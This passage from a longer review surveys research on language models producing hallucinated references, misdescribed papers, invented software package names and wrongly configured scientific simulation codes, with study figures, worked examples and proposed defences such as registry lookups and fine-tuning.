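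Others doubt that the rule will have much effect. Times Higher Education ran the headline *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, and figures from before the ban support that view. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found several times the usual rate of hallucinated references. But they estimate that 78.8% of all hallucinated references still got past moderation. Moderators were not checking reference lists systematically, so arXiv will probably catch few people under the ban unless it starts to do so.

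Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the journal versions. Rates were lower in the highest-impact journals and higher in the lowest-impact ones, with no clear trend in between. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz and colleagues finished their audit in February 2026. Some of those papers were only weeks old, and many publishers may not have known about the errors, so the figure reflects a lack of checking more than a refusal to act.

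Retraction Watch asked several publishers what they were doing about invented references. Taylor & Francis said that it sends manuscripts with suspect references back to their authors, and usually rejects a manuscript if more than a small proportion of its references are suspect. PLOS was considering screening submissions to all its journals. It does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent. Five other publishers did not reply before the short deadline.

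Editors and researchers disagree most about papers that are already published. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue in a commentary on the *Lancet* letter that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They say authors are responsible for everything in their papers, and that retractions would make others more careful. Bienz and colleagues suggest that conferences could reject such papers without review and treat fake references as misconduct on a par with fabricating data.

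Topaz prefers the milder approach of retracting a paper if its conclusions depend on the fabricated references, as they may in the paper where 18 of 30 were fabricated, and correcting it if the references are incidental. He thinks many cases are honest mistakes by people who did not check what a tool gave them. David Resnik, a research integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, also thinks the decision should depend on what the reference supports. This seems the better rule for old papers, partly because about one in 11 of the references flagged in Topaz's audit is probably real. Automatic retraction would punish some authors because a database omitted a real reference, unless a person checked each case first.

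*A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, an August 2026 post by the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis, questions why papers need so many references. He quotes a colleague who says hallucinated references are "very much typos" and don't change a paper's conclusions. If that is true, he argues, many references were only for show. He wants journals to ask for fewer references, each relevant to a claim, and a record of how the authors searched the literature. But each remaining reference would matter more, and someone would still have to check it.

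Every model in the 26-model test invented some references without web search. Some expect the problem to fade. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce a completely fabricated reference, though it still got authors and DOIs wrong. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that wholly invented references are only the "tip of the iceberg". He is more worried about AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete, which he says nobody can yet reliably detect.

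## Real sources wrongly described: a graduate astronomy class

In autumn 2025, seven first-year graduate students at the University of Arizona used chatbots to help with original research on galaxies for an astronomy course. Most spent five to ten hours with versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and all seven finished a draft paper. Five normally researched other branches of astronomy, so much of the literature was new to them.

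In *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?*, Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues (2026) report that the models gave false citations, links or summaries of papers about 20% of the time. This is the class's estimate, not a controlled count. Among the students' individual comments, the figure appears in only one, from a student who thought citations and summaries were entirely right in "maybe 80% of cases". Another student wrote that the models "usually" got the summaries and citations wrong when they looked for papers.

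### Two links to the wrong page

One student asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for studies of how the properties of young stars vary with the metallicity of the surrounding gas, meaning its share of elements heavier than helium. The model first described what seemed to be a 2025 James Webb Space Telescope study of young stars in NGC 346, a star cluster in a small nearby galaxy called the Small Magellanic Cloud. The model gave two links, and both led to a review of the chemistry of gas in the outer disks of galaxies. The page did not mention young stars, NGC 346 or the Small Magellanic Cloud. The student found similar wrong links in the rest of the answer.

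Astronomers have published Webb studies of young stars in NGC 346, so this may be a corrupted reference, in which the model described a real paper but attached the wrong links. If no such paper exists, the model attached an invented study to a real page. Either way, checking whether the links worked would not have revealed the error.

The opposite error was also common. A link would lead to the right paper, but the model's description matched it only in author and year, not in title or summary. When one student gave the models a paper and asked them to copy out a table, they sometimes returned completely different numbers. The students disagreed about whether the models could search the web, so it is unclear how many of the class's errors came from recall.

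### One model from two papers

Another student was simulating how passing clumps of dark matter disturb groups of three stars. The simulation had to include the Milky Way's tidal field, the variation in the galaxy's gravity from place to place that pulls the stars apart. The chatbot cited two papers on the galaxy's gravity and combined parameters from both, which produced a physically impossible result. ChatGPT and Gemini could not find the cause. The student knew only one of the papers at first, but eventually traced the problem to the mixed parameters and replaced them with a consistent set.

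Parameters from two good papers can clash because astronomers fit each set together. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models of a galaxy both reproduce an observed orbital speed of 220 km/s at a certain distance from the centre. The first has a heavy disk of stars and a light halo of dark matter, and the second has the reverse. The two contributions to the speed combine as

v = √(v_disk² + v_halo²)

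| Source of the parameters | Disk (km/s) | Halo (km/s) | Orbital speed (km/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First paper | 180 | 126 | 220 |
| Second paper | 126 | 180 | 220 |
| Disk from the first, halo from the second | 180 | 180 | 255 |

Each number in the last row comes from a real source, but together they make the galaxy's gravity too strong. This is conflation, like the biography that combined one Dick Hanley's birth with another's death. Checking each number against its source would not reveal the error.

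A third student, who used ChatGPT-5, asked which databases held the data for a project and how to download that data. The model repeatedly named the wrong database and wrote code to download data from archives that do not exist. When the student asked for metallicity measurements with their uncertainties, it often invented an uncertainty of 10% of the value where the literature gave none.

### What retrieval changes

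Retrieval can almost eliminate invented papers, but it is much less effective at making citations support what the answer claims. OpenScholar, a literature assistant from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, shows both effects. As Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe, it answers a question in five steps:

1. It searches 45 million open-access papers, split into passages of 250 words, and adds results from Semantic Scholar and the web.
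2. A second program ranks the passages and keeps the best, usually ten for a question that needs several papers.
3. A language model drafts an answer, with reference numbers that point to these passages.
4. The model writes up to three comments on its draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises.
5. It checks that every statement in need of a citation has one, and adds any that are missing.

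Asai and colleagues compared OpenScholar with models that had no retrieval. In computer science, GPT-4o cited an average of 5.7 papers per answer, of which 4.5 (79%) did not exist. In biomedicine, 95% of the papers it cited did not exist. The same model fabricated only 20–36% of its references in the tests described earlier, so the rate depends heavily on the task. OpenScholar, running on a small model with 8 billion weights, cited no invented papers in either field. Its design almost guarantees this, because its reference numbers can only point to passages that the search found.

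To test whether the passages supported the answers, they measured citation recall, as in the test of merged biographies, and citation precision, which is the share of citations that are relevant and necessary. They combined the two into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

For example, a system with 60% recall and 40% precision scores 48. The table shows the scores on four sets of questions that each need several papers to answer.

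| System | Computer science | Mixed sciences | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o, simple retrieval | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o in OpenScholar | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| OpenScholar's own 8B model | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| PaperQA2, a rival assistant | 48.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

Missing and superfluous citations also lower the score, so a score of 48 does not mean that 52% of the citations are false. The measure may also be very strict. The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research* (2026) reports that the system cited sources as accurately as human experts. If so, the experts were also far from perfect by this measure.

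The choice of passages mattered more than the model's final check of its own citations. The 8B model's score in computer science fell from 47.9 to 28.2 without the step that ranks passages, but only to 44.0 without the final check. When Asai and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama model of the same size more than ten passages, both its answers and its citations got worse.

*Nature* published the OpenScholar work in February 2026. According to Nature Asia (2026), the OpenScholar team stressed that systems based on language models cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

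### Links that work and claims that fail

Deep-research tools search the web many times and write a long report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models search tools and 130 questions, mostly not about science. A program extracted each claim with its citation and checked whether the link worked. A language model then judged whether the cited page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. People reviewed 50–100 of its verdicts on the facts.

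| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly all of these citations link to a working page on the right subject, so the unsupported claims are easy to miss.

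The scoring probably overstates the problem. A citation failed if the page didn't mention a fact or was unclear about it, even if the claim was true. A citation at the end of a passage applied to all the uncited sentences before it. The program also scored each source separately, so a sentence that took one fact from each of two pages could fail twice.

Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites a 2026 test that used tasks from real use of the search engine Perplexity, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tasks and scoring differ too much to rank these systems across studies, but even in the best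 result, about one citation in 17 lacked support.

More searching made the models' citations less likely to support their claims. Onweller and colleagues tested two models with seven limits on tool use, from 2 uses to 150. GPT-5.4's share of supported claims fell from 79% at a limit of 2 to 46% at 10 and 17% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6's fell less, from 80% to 58%. (The average fall was 42 percentage points, which the paper reports as 42%.) The links still worked, and the pages were still on topic.

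Onweller and colleagues think the models were overloaded with information and mixed up facts from different pages. This is plausible and would fit the decline Asai and colleagues saw when they gave a model more passages. But a report that draws on more pages probably also has more sentences that combine sources, and the scoring penalises those.

A misplaced citation is a weak sign that a claim is false, but it leaves the reader unable to check the claim from the source given. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims were supported by a page that the answer cited elsewhere, or by one that the search returned but the answer never cited. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims scored almost as high for factual accuracy (3.35 and 3.33) as claims with the right citation beside them (3.47). Claims that none of the pages supported were less accurate.

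### Where the support gets lost

A deep-research tool often passes information through several "agents", each a language model with its own task. One may summarise web pages, another turn the summaries into notes, and another write the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source tools, using 20 research tasks. They compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received, and counted four kinds of mistake:

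- The material did not fully support the sentence.
- The sentence relied on material that had no citation.
- The sentence dropped the citation altogether.
- The sentence kept only some of the citations it needed.

| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying extracts from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarising all the results of a search | 62.0% | – | – |
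| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writing a chapter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The percentages are shares of sentences that contain a mistake. Agents that handled one document at a time made few mistakes, while most of those that combined several documents made many. Weak models cannot fully explain this, because the agent that summarised single documents in MS-Agent ran on the system's weakest model, GPT-5 nano, and had the lowest error rate of all. The mistake about the tidal field also came from combining sources.

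In AI-Q, the agent that assembled the final reports introduced 84.7% of their errors. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements its material did not support, and the rest were citation faults. Hirsch and colleagues told the agent to avoid uncited information and gave it original extracts instead of another agent's notes, but this raised citation recall by only 5%. The error counts are approximate because a language model assigned the labels, which matched people's on 76% of 50 test sentences.

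### Experts who did not check the citations

Experts can miss these errors even in answers about their own papers. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built a system that answered questions about scientific papers using retrieval and Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model from 2023. Two experts asked it 68 questions about papers they had written. The team derived 20 error patterns in seven categories from the faults in its answers, and later refined the list with ten more experts.

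| Category | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Incorrect answer | Matching papers' years with the wrong content |
| Hallucination | Citing table 19 of a paper that has four tables |
| Incomplete answer | Leaving out the main limitation of a method |
| Misread question | Explaining what an optical device does when the question was how to make it |
| Poor synthesis | Describing a theme of "all three papers" with material found only in a fourth |
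| Formatting | Using different symbols from the paper's equations |
| System failure | Claiming that a paper does not describe a microphone design, although that is its whole subject |

The list separates errors that a single label such as "unsupported citation" would group together. In "reference confusion", an answer cites the wrong paper for a piece of content. In "source confusion", it mixes up the content of different papers, for example by attributing one paper's technique to another paper's experiment. Correcting the citation could fix the first error but not the second, where the statement itself is false.

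The ten additional experts were scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each chose three of their own papers, wrote 12 questions about them and commented on the answers. During the session, they first looked for faults without guidance, then worked through a list of questions based on the error patterns.

Without guidance, all ten experts noticed that the system had misinterpreted their papers, but only one deliberately checked its citations. Others found wrong citations by chance, including one who noticed errors in their own name. With the list, eight experts found invented citation details, according to the paper's table, although its text names only five. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts did not know citation errors were common and had little time to check.

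The list probably helped, since it told the experts what to look for, but they were also reviewing the answers for a second time, and no comparison group reviewed them again without the list. Its 34 questions also made it tiring to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest having software check citation details and page or table numbers, and having people check for misread findings and poor synthesis.

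Most readers are in a worse position than these experts because they have not read the cited paper, let alone written it. The astronomy students had to read the cited papers, and several opened every reference the models gave them. One also asked the model which section of a paper a claim came from, which made it easier to compare the claim with the paper.

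## Software packages that do not exist

On 17 October 2025, someone added 47 instruction files for AI agents, written by a language model, to a public code repository on GitHub. At least two of the files included instructions to update old code by running "react-codeshift", a package that did not exist. The name looks like a blend of two real package names, jscodeshift (a general tool for running programs that rewrite code) and react-codemod (a set of such programs for the React web framework).

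In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen traces the name back to those files. By January 2026, it was in 237 repositories. About 100 were direct copies of the original, one user had put the files in more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone had translated them into Japanese. On 14 January, Eriksen registered the name himself with an empty package so that nobody else could take it. The package then got one to four downloads a day, which he attributes to agents following the instructions. That is plausible, because he says unused names normally get no downloads after the first day, but the numbers are small and he reports only five days of them.

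A package is reusable code that programmers install by name from a public registry, usually PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Invented names are a security risk because people and agents may install software that nobody has vetted.

### Two million package names

In the largest study of the problem, *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of real packages.

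Code does not always show which packages it needs, so the researchers collected names in three ways. They took names from any installation commands in the answer, asked the model which packages its code required, and asked it which packages would help with the original task. They then checked each name against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

Of 2.23 million package references, 19.7% were to packages that did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. The models invented 205,474 different package names. Only 7% of the output contained an installation command, so most references came from the two follow-up questions. The rates therefore partly reflect how the models respond when asked for a list.

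Language models often repeat invented package names, though they rarely repeat invented references to papers. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back more than once for 58% of the prompts, every time for 43%, and never for 39%. Asking again would therefore fail to expose many of these errors. However, the follow-up questions in the main experiment ran with almost no randomness. If the repeat test did the same, that may explain some of the repetition.

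### How the names are formed

Spracklen and colleagues measured how far each invented Python name was from the nearest real one, but they did not count blends. Their measure was the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character additions, removals or replacements that turns one name into the other. For example, turning react-codemod into react-codeshift takes five edits, three to replace "mod" with "shi" and two to add "f" and "t".

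| Edits to the nearest real name | Share of invented Python names |
| --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 13.4% |
| 3–5 | 37.9% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% |

Most of the names are therefore not simple misspellings. The measure is poor at identifying blends, because a name made from halves of two real names can be many edits away from both.

Some names came from the wrong programming language. Of the 76,489 invented Python package names, 8.7% were names of real JavaScript packages, and fewer than 1% belonged to any of the other eight registries checked. Some of the JavaScript matches may be coincidences, since npm, the JavaScript registry, had about nine times as many names as PyPI, the Python registry. Only 0.17% of the invented names were those of deleted packages.

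*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes a case in which Llama-3.1-8B was asked for Python packages that work with tools from ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre. The model listed some real packages alongside "ecmwfr", which exists only as a package for R, a language popular with statisticians. The name was real and relevant to the subject, but the model linked it to the wrong language.

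### Five newer models

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 responses. The first versions of the paper, from May 2026, reported that 4.62–6.10% of package references were invented and that all five models had invented the same 127 names. Churilov later checked every name against the live registries, which lowered the range to 3.63–5.02% and the number of shared names to 104.

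| Model | Python references invented | JavaScript references invented | All references invented | Responses with an invented name | Declined or gave no code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
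| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per reference but the lowest per response, because it gave no code for almost a third of the prompts.

Churilov concludes that the newer models are about as good as the best commercial ones of 2024, but the comparison is inexact. He took package names only from installation commands and import statements (the lines that load a package into a program), whereas the earlier study got most of its names by asking models for them. The lowest 2024 rate he uses for comparison, 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo, also covers only Python. That model's rate for JavaScript was 4.00%.

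He also finds that open models have caught up, but he tested only one, DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion weights. Most of the open models in the 2024 study had 34 billion or fewer. Small open models still often invent package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with up to 8 billion weights and found hallucination rates from 16.1% to 47.9%.

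In 2024, JavaScript had the higher rate of invented package names, and now Python does. Churilov suggests that Python's less regular naming makes it easier to build a plausible wrong name. Part of the change could come from his method, because Python code often imports a package under a different name. For example, the correct import name for the package scikit-image is "skimage". He used a list of about 1,157 such names to remove the common cases, but rarer ones still count as invented.

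### Why models invent the same names

If the models' errors were unrelated, they would rarely agree. Between them, the five models invented 2,282 different names, of which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 605. Suppose each model had picked 700 names at random from that pool. The expected number picked by all five would be

2,282 × (700 / 2,282)⁵ ≈ 6.

The actual number was 104, so the errors must have common causes, and agreement between models does not prove that a package exists.

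Churilov suggests two explanations. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, including tutorials that call a package by an informal name. They may also extend a naming pattern too far. Four of the 104 names belong to parts of Ember, a JavaScript framework. Programmers load these parts by names such as "@ember/service", but the parts come inside Ember's main package. The models wrongly treated these names as packages that can be installed separately.

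The shared names also tend to look like real ones. Just over half are a single edit away from the name of a registered package, although some of these near matches are due to chance because millions of names are registered.

A third possible cause is wrong names in the prompts, which several models may copy. One model-written prompt asks for a tool for the web framework Flask "using the 'limiter' library", although the usual package is called Flask-Limiter. This would fit Churilov's finding that about 5% of references were invented in response to model-written prompts, compared with 2–3% for Stack Overflow questions, but he does not test it.

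Models readily accept a made-up package name from a user. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models went along with a request for help with a package that did not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip for it. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest error rate in the study, credited another non-existent package to Microsoft. Djire and colleagues found that putting made-up names in the prompt raised the rate of invented packages by up to 45 percentage points.

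### Looking the name up

The simplest defence is to look up each package name in the registry before installing anything. This is easier than checking a reference to a paper, because each language usually has one main registry and a name is either in it or not. The check does not change the model, so it cannot make the code worse, but someone still has to replace any package it rejects.

Careless checks overcount invented packages. Churilov rechecked the 3,445 names that his earlier method had flagged and removed about a third. Many of those were fragments of code that his program had mistaken for names, and others belonged to packages that had existed all along. Another error, according to Djire and colleagues, is to count modules that come with Python, such as "math", as invented because they are not on PyPI. This raised the measured rate for Python by up to 9.4 points. They argue that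 earlier studies made this mistake. But Churilov started from the 2024 study's own lists and found no such modules among his flagged names, so it is unclear whether the 2024 rates are too high.

More seriously, a lookup can pass a name it should reject. Of the 2,282 names in Churilov's study, 25 had been registered within about six months. A lookup would now find these packages, even though they did not exist when the model answered. The name react-codeshift also passes, because Eriksen registered it.

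A name can also lead to the wrong package. The list of weather packages from Llama-3.1-8B included "iris", which the researchers counted as valid because PyPI has a package of that name. But the UK Met Office's weather library Iris is on PyPI as "scitools-iris". The name in the list probably referred to that library, but a user who installed "iris" would get a different package.

In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) warn against treating a match in the registry as proof that a package is safe, and recommend that a person review every new package. Eriksen advises checking who published the package as well as whether it exists, so that the review covers the link between package and publisher.

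### Changing what the model writes

Other defences try to stop the model from producing the name at all. Spracklen and colleagues tried three in their 2024 study, on two small open models:

- **Retrieval:** a program searched descriptions of 20,000 popular packages and added the five closest matches to the prompt.
- **Self-check:** the model judged whether each package it had named was valid, and answered again without those it rejected, up to five times.
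- **Fine-tuning:** the researchers trained the model further on about 560,000 answers from the main experiment, after removing the invented names.

| Defence | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-check | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning was the most effective defence but reduced code quality the most. The share of problems that DeepSeek solved on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. According to the paper's abstract, the defences maintained code quality, which is hard to reconcile with the DeepSeek result.

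The self-check helped DeepSeek more because DeepSeek was better at recognising package names it had invented. In a separate test, it could usually distinguish real names from invented ones, while CodeLlama classified most names as valid. DeepSeek could also reject names it had just suggested, which shows that some of these errors are not simply due to gaps in what the model has learned.

Retrieval and self-checking look less dependable in the newer tests by Djire and colleagues. Retrieval cut the average rate across their eight models from 29.7% to 18.1%, but it raised the JavaScript rate for seven of them, and the average increase across all eight was 12.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect a problem with the JavaScript index or the search settings. Self-checking lowered the average to 25.6%, no better than having the model pick the most likely token at every step. It also roughly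 halved the number of Python packages the models named, so some of the improvement may have meant losing useful suggestions.

More targeted fine-tuning seems to do less harm. In *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026), a program marks every package name in a model's answers as real or invented. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before. When a prompt stops producing errors, the model rewords it and training continues, so that the model does not learn to handle only one wording.

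This cut the rate from 21.23% to 2.56% in a model with 7 billion weights, and its average coding score rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. In a model with 16 billion weights, the rate fell from 27.75% to 6.13%, but the coding score fell by 4.2 points. The 40 test prompts were rewordings of the 20 used in training, which the researchers had chosen because they provoked errors. The results therefore show that the improvement holds for reworded prompts, but not that it extends to new subjects.

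*PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names as the model writes them, with the aim of eliminating invented names. Even if that works, a real package may be no use for the task. Djire and colleagues found that only about 15% of the names their models suggested were either the package the prompt was based on or one of the nine packages most similar to it. This test is harsh, because a general-purpose package can be useful without resembling the one behind the prompt, but it gives some indication of whether a package suits the task, which a registry lookup cannot.

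## Real scientific codes described or used wrongly

A language model can describe or use a real code wrongly in at least four ways. Suppose there were a code called Dustloom that simulated the dust in discs around young stars. A model might describe it as a code for simulating galaxies, or credit it to the wrong person. It might recommend an option that Dustloom does not have. Or it might write a Dustloom input file that leaves out a force the user asked for, so that the simulation solves the wrong equations. A registry lookup can catch an invented package, but it would miss all four of these errors because the code exists.

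### Purpose and authorship

A brief search of arXiv found no study that scored models' answers about what named research codes or bioinformatics tools are for, or who wrote them. Such studies may exist elsewhere, for example in the medical literature. The error rates for papers and packages are a poor substitute because those tests covered different links.

The nearest result comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding* (Nobile, Adelmann and Sadr, 2026), in which seven small models answered questions about IPPL, a C++ library for simulations that combine particles with grids. Of 91 answers about what particular files in the library do, 54 were right, 28 partly right and nine wrong. But the models were given excerpts from the code and its documentation, and the questions concerned parts of a single library, so the result does not show how often a model misdescribes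 a whole code from memory.

### Functions and options

A program uses a library by calling its functions and setting their parameters, or options. *LibEvoBench* (2026), a test of code-writing models, sorts wrong calls by checking them against a record of what each version of a library contains. The examples below, from the numerical library NumPy, are added for illustration.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
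| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown | The name has never appeared in any recorded version | "np.remove_gaps", an invented function |
| Anachronistic | The name exists in some version, but not the one requested | "np.float", which NumPy removed in version 1.24 |
| Invalid | The function exists in the requested version but is not the intended one | "np.mean" where the task needs "np.nanmean", which skips missing values |

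The first two types also apply to parameters and usually stop the program with an error message, while a call of the third type may run and return a wrong number. Anachronistic calls are expected because models learn from code written over many years for different versions of a library.

A model can also call a real function on the wrong kind of object. For example, "groupby" works on tables from the data library pandas but not on NumPy arrays. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), a program that checks code rewritten for a new version of a library, distinguishes such misplaced functions from invented ones. To catch them, it has to identify the kind of object each call acts on and then check that object's documentation. Parameters are simpler to check because a function's signature, the line that defines it, lists the parameters it accepts. The testing tool in *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided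 Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (2026) compares parameters with the signature and removes any that are invented or out of date.

In *CelloAI Benchmarks*, Atif, Chopra and colleagues (2026) had models write documentation for functions in scientific code. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b could see each function's signature, but about 7–8% of the parameters and return values it described were not in the reference documentation. It left out almost none of those the reference listed.

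Models probably do worse on codes with little public documentation. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, argue that models are more likely to hallucinate when working with private code and proprietary libraries, because they have seen too little of them in training. Many research codes are public but have few users, so the same reasoning may apply to them.

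Language models also make mistakes with widely used, well-documented codes. In *Physics simulation capabilities of LLMs*, Ali-Dib and Menou (2023) tested GPT-4 on 47 problems that used four well-documented packages, including REBOUND for planetary orbits and Dedalus for fluids. They judged that about 40% of the solutions could plausibly pass as graduate coursework. GPT-4 tended to invent plausible parts of the packages and mixed up versions, even though the prompts named the version to use. It also handled physical units badly. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

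People make similar mistakes, including in two of the paper's own sample programs. The Dedalus sample uses an object called "solver" before creating it, so Python would stop with an error. The REBOUND sample advances the solar system by 100 time units, which the paper describes as 100 years. In REBOUND's default units, a year lasts 2π time units, so the simulation would cover only about 16 years. This mistake is harder to notice because the program would run normally and print believable orbits.

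### From an input file back to an equation

A simulation can also run normally while solving a different equation from the one intended. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this error in MOOSE, an open-source framework for simulating processes such as heat flow and the deformation of solids. Users describe a simulation in an input file. The file lists "kernels", which each add a term to the equation, and separate objects for boundary conditions.

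For example, the temperature T of a solid with density ρ, heat capacity c and thermal conductivity k follows

ρc ∂T/∂t − ∇·(k∇T) = 0

The first term is the heat stored as the temperature changes, and the second is the heat that flows away. To solve the equation numerically, MOOSE multiplies it by a test function ψ and integrates over the solid's volume V. Integrating the second term by parts gives the "weak form":

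∫ ψρc ∂T/∂t dV + ∫ k∇ψ·∇T dV − ∮ ψk∇T·n dS = 0

The last integral is over the solid's surface S, and n points outwards from it. The HeatConductionTimeDerivative kernel supplies the first integral, the HeatConduction kernel supplies the second, and the boundary conditions determine the third. If the file lacks the first kernel, MOOSE solves ∇·(k∇T) = 0, which describes a solid whose temperature has stopped changing. In one of the paper's examples, a model left out this kernel when asked to simulate changing temperatures in a steel rod. The simulation finished without an error, but it showed no change over time.

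Since each kernel has a known meaning, a program can work backwards from the file to the equation:

1. It reads whether the simulation is steady or changes over time.
2. It looks up each kernel in a table and records the variable, the type of term and the coefficient. It lists any unknown kernels separately and leaves them out of the score.
3. It records the boundary conditions, starting conditions and material properties.
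4. It matches the file's variables to those in the request by the terms that act on them, so that different names do not count as errors.
5. It compares the result with a structured list of the physics requested, which Song and colleagues call a "contract".

The table covers 99.5% of the kernels in the study's reference files. The comparison itself uses no language model. Its result is the Intent Fidelity Score (IFS):

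IFS = 1 − (total weight of failed checks) / (total weight of all checks)

A missing time derivative has a weight of 4, a wrong main term 3, a wrong type of boundary condition 2 and a wrong value 1. Suppose a simplified contract for the rod has a time derivative, a conduction term, two boundary conditions and a conductivity value, with a total weight of 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 12. A file without the time derivative would score 1 − 4/12 ≈ 0.67. A file whose conductivity is wrong, even by a factor of ten, would score 1 − 1/12 ≈ 0.92, above the 0.85 that Song and colleagues require.

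The checks come from the items in the contract, so the formula does not show how much an unrequested term lowers the score. The program does report such terms as errors.

### A missing link between two variables

One test case asked for a simulation of two quantities, v and u, along a line one metre long. Both diffuse, v decays, and u forms in proportion to v. If D is the diffusion coefficient, the equations are

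∂v/∂t = D ∂²v/∂x² − 0.5v

∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x² + 0.5v

When asked to list the physics, the model gave the right terms and boundary conditions. But when it wrote the input file directly from the request, it made two mistakes:

| Part of the request for u | What the file contained |
| --- | --- |
| Production from v (+0.5v) | Nothing, because the CoupledForce kernel was missing |
| No flow through the right-hand end | A fixed value at that end |

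The file ran without an error, but v had no effect on u. The request set u to zero at the start and at the left-hand end. If the fixed value at the right-hand end was also zero, u would have stayed at zero throughout.

The file scored 0.62. The program reported both faults to the model, which added the kernel and changed the boundary condition. After this one round of corrections, the file scored 0.98. Song and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.02 to a small mismatch in a coefficient.

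### Files that run but are wrong

Song and colleagues tested this approach on 220 cases with reference files written by experts. They compared two kinds of feedback to the model, the error log from running its file and the list of errors in the equation. In both versions, the same software also repaired mechanical faults, such as missing settings.

| Model | Feedback | Runs | Runs, IFS at least 0.85 | Runs, IFS below 0.85 |
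| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Error log | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equation errors | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Error log | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
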